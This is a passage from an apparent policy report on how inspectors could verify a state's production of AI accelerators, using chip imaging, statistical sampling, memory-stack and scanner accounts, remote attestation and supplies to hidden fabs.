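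Imaging is also slow. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing one layer of a 400 mm² die would take about 20 months. The finest features of a 7 nm-class chip are roughly half as far apart as those of a 28 nm chip, so the images would need about four times as many pixels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes scanning only the security circuits. It also suggests using a separate copy of the chip for each layer so that several microscopes can work at once, though this would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

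Specialists already examine small areas of 7 nm-class chips this way. Ahmad and Wagner, for example, studied the finest wires of SMIC's newest process. But measuring a few wires is much easier than checking every cell in a security circuit, and the smallest process in the published full-layout comparisons described here is 28 nm.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to test whether better microscopes would have solved the problem. They recorded the positions of the vertical contacts in each type of cell and averaged many examples to remove noise. With this method they found all the changes in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed.

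But even sharper images of this kind would not distinguish the lookalike pairs they found, because both cells in a pair have their contacts in the same places. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none that matched exactly. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Their processor backdoor needed only two or three swapped cells, though they did not manufacture it. They expect more lookalikes on smaller processes, but they base this on only four libraries, none from a 7 nm-class process.

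Designers can address this problem by leaving lookalike cells out of the chip. When the researchers barred the nine cell types in the five pairs from their 28 nm design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A fab could still put a barred cell into a chip, but the cell would no longer look like the one it replaced. An agreement should apply this rule to the reference layout, at least for the security circuits, after inspectors have checked the fab's cell library for lookalikes.

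The rule would not stop every alteration. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom to alter its chips, and a national fab under government orders has nearly that much freedom. Microscopes that can show doping would help, but imaging a whole die with them would be slow and expensive.

The table compares the four kinds of examination.

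| Examination | Finest detail | Time per accelerator | Main cost | Damage | Use on 7 nm-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response tests | None, as they test behaviour only | Perhaps half an hour | A test board | None | Works on any process |
| Infrared camera | About 1 micron | Probably an hour or two | A modified camera | None, if the cooler comes off cleanly | Could show large blocks, but not cells |
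| X-ray ptychography | 4–19 nm | Too long for a whole die | Time at a synchrotron | Usually destroys the accelerator | Shown on a small piece |
| Electron microscope | Single cells and wires | Weeks for a small block | Microscopes and specialists | Destroys the chip | Shown on small areas |

### How many accelerators to examine

Suppose *M* of the *N* accelerators made in a year are bad. A randomly chosen accelerator is good with probability 1 − *M*/*N*, so a sample of *n* contains no bad ones with a probability of about (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability *p*, inspectors need

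*n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)*

The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same accelerator twice, which makes the sample slightly larger than necessary. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad accelerator among the hypothetical line's 694,000, they would need to sample 207 if 10,000 were bad and 2,078 if 1,000 were bad.

The number of accelerators inspectors must examine depends far more on the share that are bad than on the total. Baker's estimate of 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year uses the same formula but is much higher because bad chips are a tiny share of the 2.5 billion he assumes. He multiplies the result by the number of times a year inspectors must repeat the check, which matters if owners can tamper with chips later. At a fab, each accelerator leaves the line once, so one sample spread over the year is enough.

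Baker's formula also assumes that an examination never misses a bad chip. If it finds a bad chip only with probability *s*, inspectors have to replace *M* with *sM*:

| Bad accelerators | Test finds all | Test finds 70% | Test finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 29 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 207 | 296 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 2,078 | 2,969 | 4,157 |

The 70% column matches the share of changes that Puschner and colleagues found at 28 nm, but inspectors should not simply use it for electron microscopy. A larger sample makes up for misses that happen by chance, as when dust covers a cell on one die. An altered mask, however, puts the same change into every die it prints. If the microscope cannot show that change, inspectors will miss it no matter how many dies they sample.

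### Drawing the sample

These numbers apply only if the fab cannot influence which accelerators the inspectors examine. If it could choose, it would hand over good ones, and even 100,000 tests would find nothing. The fab also must not learn the choice in advance, or it could keep altered wafers out of the packages due for testing.

At the packaging plant, inspectors could pick identifiers from the register every day, as in Shavit's proposal. The fab might suspect the inspectors of singling out certain products, so each side could contribute a random number, and the two numbers combined would determine the picks. Both sides would draw their numbers only after the plant had closed the day's register. If they exchanged hashes of their numbers before revealing them, neither could change its number after seeing the other's.

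The plant would then bring the chosen accelerators from the store, and each would have to sign a challenge with its registered key so that the plant could not substitute another. Inspectors should include accelerators that are waiting for repair or that the plant says it has already packed. They should also draw samples throughout the year, because a fab at full production could make 10,000 altered accelerators in about five days, and a sample from any other week would contain none of them.

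### A tiered plan

Response tests are quick and harmless, so inspectors can run many of them, while they can afford only a few destructive examinations. For the invented line, a reasonable yearly plan would be:

| Examination | Accelerators a year | What it would detect with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Response tests on the inspectors' board | 2,100, or about 6 a day | 1,000 accelerators with a missing or broken feature |
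| Infrared photographs | 210, or about 4 a week | 10,000 with a large block missing, added or moved |
| Electron microscopy of the security circuits | 20 | 100,000 with altered cells or wires that the microscope can show |

The electron microscopes would account for most of the cost. If the security circuits cover 2 mm² and inspectors photograph five layers (the cells and the four wiring layers above them), one die would take about 1,500 hours at a quarter of the speed of the 28 nm experiment. Twenty dies, each from a different accelerator, would keep five microscopes busy for a year if each ran 70% of the time. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost $3 million, or a little over $4 for each accelerator the line makes. Inspecting one of an accelerator's two dies should be enough, because a working licence check on either would stop the accelerator from running freely, so a cheater would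 normally have to alter both.

Petrie's scattered security blocks would make this work much faster. A cheater would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks on a die, so inspectors would need to examine only a few. If a cheater altered half the blocks, five chosen at random would include at least one altered block 97% of the time. At the same microscope speed, photographing one layer of five blocks would take less than half an hour, plus the time to prepare the die.

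The plan works well against a fab that leaves a feature out, but is weakest against a small batch of chips with a hidden bypass. If 10,000 accelerators had such a bypass, they would pass the response tests, the infrared camera would probably not show the bypass, and there would be only a 25% chance that the 20 dies examined under the microscope included any of these chips. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on the mask comparison and the scanner log to catch such a batch.

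A state that wanted a secret bypass would have good reason to put it in every accelerator, because the state would not need a second set of masks and nobody else would know how to use the bypass. Inspectors could then find it by examining a single die, provided they could recognise the change. They should therefore examine at least one die of each new design far more thoroughly than the rest, if necessary with X-rays and doping-sensitive microscopes, and then compare later samples with it.

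A failed test would not prove cheating, since accelerators can also break. The register records which wafer each die came from, so inspectors could look up the about 63 other good dies from the same wafer as the failed one and test the accelerators that contain them. An altered mask would affect all of these dies, whereas an accidental defect would usually affect only one.

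## Checking declared output against memory supply and chips in use

All the counts so far take place at plants where the fab or its partners keep the records. Inspectors can also test the fab's declared output against the supply of memory, which another company makes, and the number of accelerators installed in data centres. If the hypothetical line hid 10,000 accelerators, it would need about 44,000 extra memory stacks, and somebody would have to install the accelerators in a data centre before they could do any work.

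The memory count also covers accelerators whose dies were made outside the declared fab. For example, the fab's wafer records don't cover Huawei's old TSMC dies, but accelerators built from those dies still need memory.

### How independent the other records are

The value of a second set of records depends on who is cheating. Suppose managers at the packaging plant secretly sell 10,000 accelerators without the memory maker's knowledge. The memory maker's delivery records would show 44,000 more stacks than the declared packages used. If the government organises the violation, however, it can order the memory maker to omit those stacks from its records and the data centres to omit the accelerators from theirs. All three sets of records would then agree despite being false. Published plans do little to address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the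 United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Company accounts would not help much. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and now publishes its results. Its revenue was about $40 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, 44,000 stacks of 24 GB would cost about $16 million, or 0.04% of that revenue, which is too little for investors to notice.

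Foreign suppliers' shipping records are more independent, because Beijing cannot alter those of a company like Samsung. But US export controls have ended the legal trade in these stacks, so the records now cover only old stock. They may also be misleading. Patel and colleagues found that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. A memory maker's books could show those stacks as sold for an ordinary product, even though a Chinese packaging plant could remove and reuse them. Patel and colleagues believe that this trade stopped after they exposed it.

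If the government itself might be cheating, inspectors would therefore have to count stacks at the memory plants, much as they count wafers at the fab. Cheating would still be harder, because the government would have to hide matching quantities from inspectors at several plants at once.

### The memory account

At four memory stacks per package, the invented line's 771,000 packages a year need 3.08 million stacks. If the suppliers recorded delivering 3.3 million, 216,000 stacks would be unexplained, enough for 54,000 packages, of which about 48,600 would survive assembly. At three stacks per package, the same memory would be enough for 72,000 packages.

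There are many innocent explanations for such a surplus, and inspectors can check each of them.

| Possible explanation | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The plant is building up its stock | A physical count of the stacks in store |
| Stacks arrived in December for packages started in January | Delivery dates and the dates on which packages started |
| Stacks failed a test on arrival | The supplier's record of returns, and the faulty stacks |
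| Workers replaced faulty stacks while repairing packages | Repair records, and the stacks they removed |
| Engineers used stacks in trials | Trial records, and the trial packages |
| The plant sold stacks to another company | The buyer's own memory account |

The entire surplus of 216,000 memory stacks could be explained by stock-building, because the line uses that many in less than four weeks. Inspectors would have to see the stacks, since a state that had diverted them could also forge a record of returns. If they found 150,000 in the store and 40,000 faulty ones back at the supplier, 26,000 would remain unexplained. Those would be enough for about 5,900 finished accelerators, which is below the detection goal of 10,000.

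To meet that goal, inspectors have to account for all but about 1.4% of the stacks. This would be easier if they tracked stacks individually. The industry standard for HBM gives every stack a serial number that a tester can read electronically. At the final test, the packaging plant could record each accelerator's identity with the serial numbers of its four stacks. Inspectors would then know which stacks were missing, and if one later turned up in a data centre, they would know that someone had diverted it.

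A memory maker can also hide stacks by exaggerating its losses, just as a fab can hide dies. The opportunity is large in China because losses there are high. CXMT expects only 20% to 30% of its newest type of HBM, HBM3E, to be usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which relies on two unnamed sources. If a maker declared a yield of 20% but achieved 30%, it would have 50% more stacks than it declared. That would give the invented line's supplier another 1.54 million stacks, enough for 385,000 packages.

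Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects at memory plants as well. The best place is where workers stack the memory dies, because ordinary memory does not go through that step. CXMT is building a stacking plant in Shanghai, which Tom's Hardware expects to be ready by the end of 2026. But Patel and colleagues note that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also preparing to stack dies from CXMT's wafers, so inspectors would need access to their plants too.

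A shortage of memory is as informative as a surplus. If the suppliers had delivered only 2.9 million stacks but the line had started 771,000 packages, about 184,000 stacks would have come from the plant's earlier stock or an undeclared source. An undeclared source would be worrying even if every accelerator on the line was in order, because it could also supply other plants.

### Where China's HBM comes from

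Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the American controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance date.

It is hard to tell how much of this stock is left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight, and assumes that a fifth of all packages failed. That leaves about 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026. The remainder would be 3.6 million if a tenth of packages had failed and 2.3 million if a quarter had. The difference would be enough for more than 330,000 packages on the invented line. An agreement should therefore require the state to declare its loose memory stacks on the first day and store them under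 seal, like its loose dies.

Domestic HBM production is only beginning. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the 2026 expansion will reach accelerators in 2027. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November 2026 that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything.

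Huawei's memory supply adds another uncertainty. Its Ascend 950 chips are its first accelerators with memory designed in-house, and the company has given few details of how the memory is made, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei has no memory fab and has not named the company that makes the memory. Inspectors cannot compare a packaging plant's records with those of an unknown supplier, so the declarations would have to name every company that makes or stacks memory for accelerators.

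### A forecast based on memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues used the memory supply to forecast Huawei's output. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Without more foreign HBM, they wrote, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026.

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to a figure from the market research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). That was already nearly twice what the forecast allowed from domestic HBM for the whole year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 shows where the memory may have come from.

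| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 | Records inspectors could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | Sales of ordinary memory, mixed with sales for phones |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Samsung's old shipping records for the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | The two makers' deliveries |
| Ascend 950DT | Stacks smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Probably none |

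Epoch AI's figure for domestic HBM, enough for 240,000 accelerators, is close to the original forecast, though Tom's Hardware's account of CXMT and XMC suggests that even this may be too high. The forecast was wrong mainly because Huawei built half its accelerators with a different kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered and called unsuitable for leading language models. Smuggling explains less than half of the gap between the forecast and Epoch AI's total, which would still be about 1.27 million without the stacks smuggled in 2025 and 2026.

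HBM has become scarce, as predicted. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. But an inspectorate that inferred China's total output from the country's own HBM production would have greatly underestimated it. On Epoch AI's figures, only 16% of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 would appear in the delivery records of a Chinese HBM maker.

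IDC's count is a useful check on errors of that size, but it is too coarse for the detection goal. It gives Cambricon 5% of the 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in six months, or about 100,000. Rounding to the nearest per cent could make that figure about 10,000 chips too high or too low.

### Accelerators that use other memory

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, while Tom's Hardware describes the chip's memory as HBM. The memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which needs a lot of computation and relatively little memory traffic.

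Counting LPDDR at the supplier would reveal little. Each 950PR has 128 GB, so finishing 10,000 accelerators would take about 1.4 million GB if 10% were lost in assembly. That is enough for nearly 120,000 phones with 12 GB each, and Chinese customers buy more than 250 million phones a year. A memory maker could therefore hide all of it among its sales to phone makers. Some designers also bond memory directly onto the processor, which leaves no separate stacks to count.

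Inspectors could instead count package substrates, the small, dense circuit boards that connect chip packages to the server. Each accelerator uses one, whatever its type of memory, and it is far larger than a phone processor's. Large server processors use similar substrates, so inspectors would need the accounts of those processors' makers too. A state could also make substrates secretly more easily than HBM. Still, for a design like the 950PR, a substrate count would probably be more useful than a memory count.

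Inspectors have to account for HBM across the whole country. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also want CXMT's stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If inspectors checked only the stacks sold to one packaging plant, the state could divert stacks officially sold to another.

### Matching chips in use to the register

Once accelerators are in data centres, inspectors can challenge them remotely and look up their identities in the register. An identity that the packaging plant reported as scrapped should never respond. If one identity responds from two cities at the same moment, someone has copied a key. If an accelerator has no entry in the register, someone made it or put it into use outside the agreed procedure.

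Scher and Thiergart compare remote checks with sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras. Inspectors could start at once but would need access to the buildings. Remote checks don't need that access and may disclose no more than a chip's general location, but they require new chips or an extra processor beside each old chip.

Suppose that 640,000 of the invented line's 694,000 accelerators respond in a given month and 54,000 do not. The missing responses would be weak evidence of diversion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that remote location checks give limited visibility while chips are in transit or in warehouses. The line ships about 13,300 accelerators a week, so if four weeks usually pass between shipment and installation, about 53,000 would not respond for that reason alone. Others may have broken down, and a broken accelerator would look the same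 as a diverted one. If 3% of a year's accelerators failed in service, that would be about 21,000, twice the detection goal.

The agreement could make silence more informative by setting deadlines. Each accelerator might have to respond within 60 days of shipment and every 30 days after that. If one missed a deadline, inspectors could require its owner to show it to them. They would only need to check a random sample. If 10,000 of the 54,000 silent accelerators were in a secret data centre, a random sample of 15 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. Owners would have to produce the chosen accelerators within hours, before anyone could fetch them from the secret site.

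A broken accelerator cannot produce a cryptographic signature, so inspectors need another way to identify it. Before shipment, the packaging plant could photograph a small area of each package under a microscope, where the tiny scratches and grains would be hard to copy, and store the picture in the register. Owners should return broken accelerators for inspectors to identify and destroy, rather than just report them as thrown away.

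*Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests starting with cheap remote checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. It also offers the option of a video tour directed by an auditor, which costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, and AI can now generate a false video feed. A visit is worth the expense for accelerators that have missed a deadline.

### Why inspectors have to choose the chips

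Attestation tests whether registered accelerators are where they should be. It cannot reveal unregistered ones, because their owner will not connect them to the inspectors' server. All 694,000 registered accelerators could respond on time while another 50,000 ran unregistered in a different hall. More frequent checks or stronger cryptography would not reveal them.

Inspectors can find such accelerators by sampling physical locations instead of registered identities. They would use a verified floor plan of every declared data centre to pick racks and slots at random, then test whatever they found there. They should connect their own cable directly to the accelerator so that the owner could not relay the challenge to a registered accelerator elsewhere. They should also challenge the accelerator at the registered location at the same time, in case the two share a copied key.

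Suppose inspectors test 3,000 accelerators and find every one in the register. The formula that set the sample sizes for finished accelerators also works in reverse. At 95% confidence, the largest share *q* that could be unregistered is

*q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%*

Inspectors could then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the accelerators in the sampled data centres were unregistered. If those data centres held 2 million accelerators, the limit would be about 2,000. A sample of 600 would be enough for a higher limit of 10,000.

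Testing a random sample of accelerators works only if every accelerator has the same chance of selection. Suppose a state has 100 declared data centres and keeps 10,000 unregistered accelerators in two of them. If inspectors visited ten data centres at random and tested 300 accelerators in each, they would have an 81% chance of missing both sites. If they spread the same 3,000 tests evenly over all 100, they would expect to find about 15 unregistered accelerators. To save travel, they could keep cameras at every site and send local teams to the slots selected for testing. The cameras would record anyone removing accelerators before the team arrived.

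In the first years, most accelerators would predate the agreement and lack a suitable identity. Inspectors would have to record these when the agreement began, perhaps with a sealed tag and a microscope photograph. Otherwise, an owner could claim that any unregistered accelerator predated the agreement. A good early test would be a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, where The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI lists four memory stacks per 950DT, so the site would hold at least 640,000 stacks. Inspectors could read the serial numbers of a sample of stacks to learn whether they came from declared suppliers.

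The 0.1% limit applies only to data centres that inspectors have sampled. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Even a perfect result from those buildings would leave the other 85% of chips untested. Inspectors would have to rely on declarations to locate most of these, and a state would omit the buildings it wanted to hide.

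Small sites are easy to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a data centre with the power of 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling machines as a hospital or a hotel, and that one with the power of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. About 50 such containers would hold 10,000 of the invented accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that outsiders cannot rule out data centres with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state conceals its sites. Sampling can therefore keep undeclared accelerators out of large, declared data centres, but inspectors need the counts at the fab and the memory plants to put an upper limit on how many could be elsewhere.

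### Comparing the accounts

Together, the accounts can show where accelerators went missing. The table covers the invented line over one year and assumes each violation involves 10,000 finished accelerators with four HBM stacks each. "Balanced" means inspectors can explain every item. The top row gives the quantities inspectors would expect before subtracting accelerators in transit or broken down.

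| Wafers | Good dies | Certificates | Memory stacks | Chips in use | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1,542,000 | 694,000 | 3,084,000 | 694,000 | Expected quantities |
| 346 missing | Balanced | Balanced | 44,000 unexplained | Balanced | Someone took wafers from the fab and is packaging the dies at an undeclared plant |
| Balanced | 22,000 missing | Balanced | 44,000 unexplained | Balanced | Someone took good dies after wafer test, perhaps by labelling them as rejects |
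| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | 44,000 unexplained | Balanced | Uncounted memory in store, or accelerators made with dies from an old stockpile or another fab |
| 346 missing | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Someone is storing the wafers, or using memory from an undeclared source |
| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | 44,000 too few delivered | Balanced | The plant has an undeclared memory supplier or drew on undeclared stock |
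| Balanced | Balanced | 10,000 too many | Balanced | Balanced | The signers certified devices that were not accelerators from this line, perhaps to unlock hidden ones |
| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | 10,000 silent past the deadline | Owners diverted accelerators after shipment or failed to report breakdowns |
| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | One identity answers from two places | Someone copied a private key |
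| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Unregistered accelerators found | Another plant made them with its own memory supply, or the state hid old stock |
| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | The state is complying, or it has a separate supply chain that inspectors have not found |

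## Looking for undeclared production

A state can make accelerators at a plant that none of the accounts cover, such as the second plant in the earlier example, which starts 500 wafers a month, and every account will still balance. Inspectors therefore have to search the rest of the country as well as count at the plants they know about.

### Three places to hide a production line

An operator could hide undeclared production inside a declared fab by putting extra machines behind a wall or printing undeclared wafers on declared machines. Power, water, gases and trained staff are already on site, so almost nothing would change outside the building. Inspectors would have to detect this production from inside, by checking floor plans, masks, wafer carriers and what passes through the gate.

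An operator could secretly convert a fab declared for older chips to make accelerators. A fab that makes 28 nm-class chips already has immersion scanners, but it would need new masks, more etching and film-coating machines, more precise alignment, and engineers who know a 7 nm-class process. The building could stay as it is. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes SMIC testing a scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm work. Hua Hong has already moved openly from older chips to 7 nm-class ones, though it is unclear whether it converted an existing line or equipped a new one.

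To make chips **at a secret site**, the state would have to build or refit a factory, connect it to power and water, fill it with machines and recruit several hundred people. This would leave the most signs outside the building, but inspectors would have no declaration to compare them with.

A partial conversion would barely disturb the older fab. Suppose it starts 40,000 wafers a month, with ten immersion exposures each, and has three scanners that can each process 275 wafers an hour. The scanners are then busy 66% of the time. Adding 500 accelerator wafers a month, with 35 exposures each, would raise that to 69%.

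### Keeping an account of the scanners

Wherever the state hides the line, the line needs time on an immersion scanner. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of these machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts its market share at 98.7%. Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's 7 nm lines use scanners from both companies.

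With so few suppliers, inspectors could keep an account of scanners much like the one for wafers:

*scanners delivered + scanners built at home − scanners exported or destroyed = scanners found*

Inspectors would start with the scanner suppliers' lists of serial numbers, buyers and delivery addresses. The state would declare where each scanner is now, including those still in crates. Inspectors would visit every scanner and read the serial numbers on its frame, lens and laser, because a workshop could build one working scanner from the parts of several. They would also need second-hand dealers' records.

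Sales records may not reflect how a machine is used after it arrives. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), another think tank, told a US House committee that Chinese firms may import some immersion scanners for making older chips, then store them or use them on more advanced lines.

Service records are better evidence of location. The American Enterprise Institute writes that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. If ASML's engineers last saw a machine three years ago, inspectors should ask to see it. The laser's main components wear out with use, so a scanner that needs them replaced unusually often is probably printing more than its owner has declared.

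Supplier records can help track chipmaking machines, but they may not settle suspicions about an undeclared one. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary asked ASML whether one of its extreme-ultraviolet scanners had reached China, where the company has never had permission to sell them. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that ASML answered with a document counting 314 such machines in use worldwide and 26 out of service, none of them in China. ASML said it could automatically detect when a machine lost its connection and that customers could not move one without its help. US officials remained suspicious but showed no proof that a machine was in China.

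Immersion scanners are a harder case because they are older and more numerous, and Chinese fabs have modified them without the supplier's help. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that the fabs spent two years getting more out of their existing machines with upgrades from secondary channels. ASML's records might therefore be right about a scanner's location but wrong about its capability.

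### How many wafers one scanner can print

The number of wafers a scanner can support each month is

*wafers = speed × share of time in use × hours in the month ÷ exposures per wafer*

An immersion scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can support about 4,000 wafer starts a month if each wafer needs 35 immersion exposures. The hypothetical line starts 2,000 wafers a month, so it would need only about half of one scanner's time.

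The speed comes from the American Enterprise Institute, which gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the model that makes up most of China's recent purchases. That is probably too fast for the invented line, because manufacturers usually quote speeds for wafers on which the scanner prints about 100 rectangles. The line's masks hold one die each, so its scanner has to print 143 rectangles per wafer.

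The number of exposures per wafer is less certain. According to the institute, about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each, for a total of 24 to 48, and other layers may need one each. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a published comparison that counts about 19 masks for the most finely patterned layers up to the second layer of wiring. So 35 is plausible but may be low. The earlier example was deliberately cautious in assuming 60 exposures per wafer and 90,000 exposures a month from each scanner. Nobody outside the fabs knows what share of the time the scanners are in use.

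| Assumptions | Share of one scanner the invented line needs | Accelerators a year from one hidden scanner | Scanner time for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 wafers an hour, 70% use, 35 exposures | 50% | 1.39 million | 2.6 days |
| 275 wafers an hour, 70% use, 60 exposures | 85% | 813,000 | 4.5 days |
| 90,000 exposures a month, 60 exposures per wafer | 133% | 520,000 | 7 days |

On any of these assumptions, one scanner missing from the records could print at least 50 times the detection goal of 10,000 accelerators a year, if the plant had enough of the other machines. Inspectors therefore cannot accept a list of scanners that is only 99% complete.

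The table also shows why adding up scanner use across the country would not reveal undeclared production. The wafers for 10,000 accelerators need at most a week of one machine's time, and repeated exposures on a few hundred machines would easily hide that much use. Inspectors can use the account to locate the scanners, but they need other evidence of what each one prints.

### How many scanners China has

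Published figures are rough. The American Enterprise Institute refers to several hundred immersion scanners and estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 in 2024. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 deep-ultraviolet machines imported between 2021 and 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number now running at more than 300. The last two figures may include older deep-ultraviolet machines that do not use immersion. ASML could supply an exact list of its own deliveries, but outsiders' estimates could be off by dozens of machines.

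The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A crated scanner has no usage log and needs no service visits, so inspectors should seal the crates and check them regularly.

China would need few of these machines to print all its advanced chips. Its reported output of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month would occupy about 5 scanners on the fastest assumptions in the table and 13 on the slowest. Even 60,000 wafers a month, the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity for 2026, would need no more than 40. Most of the fleet must be printing memory and older chips, so a state would find spare scanner time there.

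### Domestic scanners and lost service records

China's own lithography industry will make the account harder to keep. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002 to build Chinese scanners, has mainly sold machines for chip packaging. The AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of its 90 nm-class scanner and little evidence for its rumoured 28 nm one. Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the Huawei spin-off SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, appears to be ahead. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm-class immersion scanner in September 2025.

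The two efforts may now have merged. A single unnamed source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company in which SMEE and Yuliangsheng hold shares, makes China's first domestic immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware reports that engineers from both firms are thought to have moved to the company. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) gives reported production targets of about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

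Domestic scanners may be years from printing 7 nm-class chips commercially. The AI Futures Project, extrapolating from ASML's history, expects them to do so in the mid-2030s. It compares the scanner that Yuliangsheng planned for 2027 with a 2009 ASML model, which could print 28 nm chips and perhaps, with serious yield problems, finer ones. But a state that wanted a secret batch of accelerators could accept yields that no company would. The fab could also use domestic scanners for its older chips and move its ASML machines to accelerators. A domestic scanner running at half the speed assumed for ASML's could free enough time on the ASML machines to print the invented line's whole output at 35 exposures per wafer.

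No foreign company has a list of these machines, so inspectors would have to count them at the factory that builds them. For now, foreign parts suppliers could provide a partial check, because some critical parts still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware. A scanner also has to work with a matched machine that coats and develops the wafers, and Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for those in 2022. An order for one of those machines with no matching declared scanner would be worth investigating.

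American policy could end the service records even sooner. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims to stop allied companies from selling immersion scanners to China and servicing those already there. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that a House committee approved a narrower version, but neither chamber had passed it by mid-October. The Dutch government has rejected the bill.

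The American Enterprise Institute favours ending ASML's service in China, and IO+ reports why this would be effective, since yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. But ending service would make a future inspectorate's work harder, because ASML's engineers would stop visiting the machines and Chinese technicians would learn to maintain them. A state with its own technicians could also keep a hidden scanner running for years. Negotiators who wanted an agreement on fabs would therefore have good reason to let ASML continue its service visits in exchange for access to the records.

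### Materials, power and water

A hidden production line also needs supplies. The quantities below are for 500 accelerator wafers a month. They assume 2 millilitres of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) per immersion exposure, and 8 cubic metres of water and 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer.

| Supply | Amount a month | Other users | Does it point to AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
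| Blank 300 mm wafers | 500, plus test wafers | Every modern fab | No |
| Immersion photoresist | 35 litres | Fabs for memory, phone chips and many older chips | No, only to immersion lithography |
| Special gases | Regular deliveries of cylinders | Other fabs, display and solar-cell factories | No |
| Water for purification | 4,000 cubic metres | Any industry, or a few hundred homes | No |
| Electricity | 1 million kilowatt-hours | Any industry | No |

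Blank wafers would be the easiest supply to hide. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT alone to start processing around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 500 wafers a month would equal about 0.14% of its purchases.

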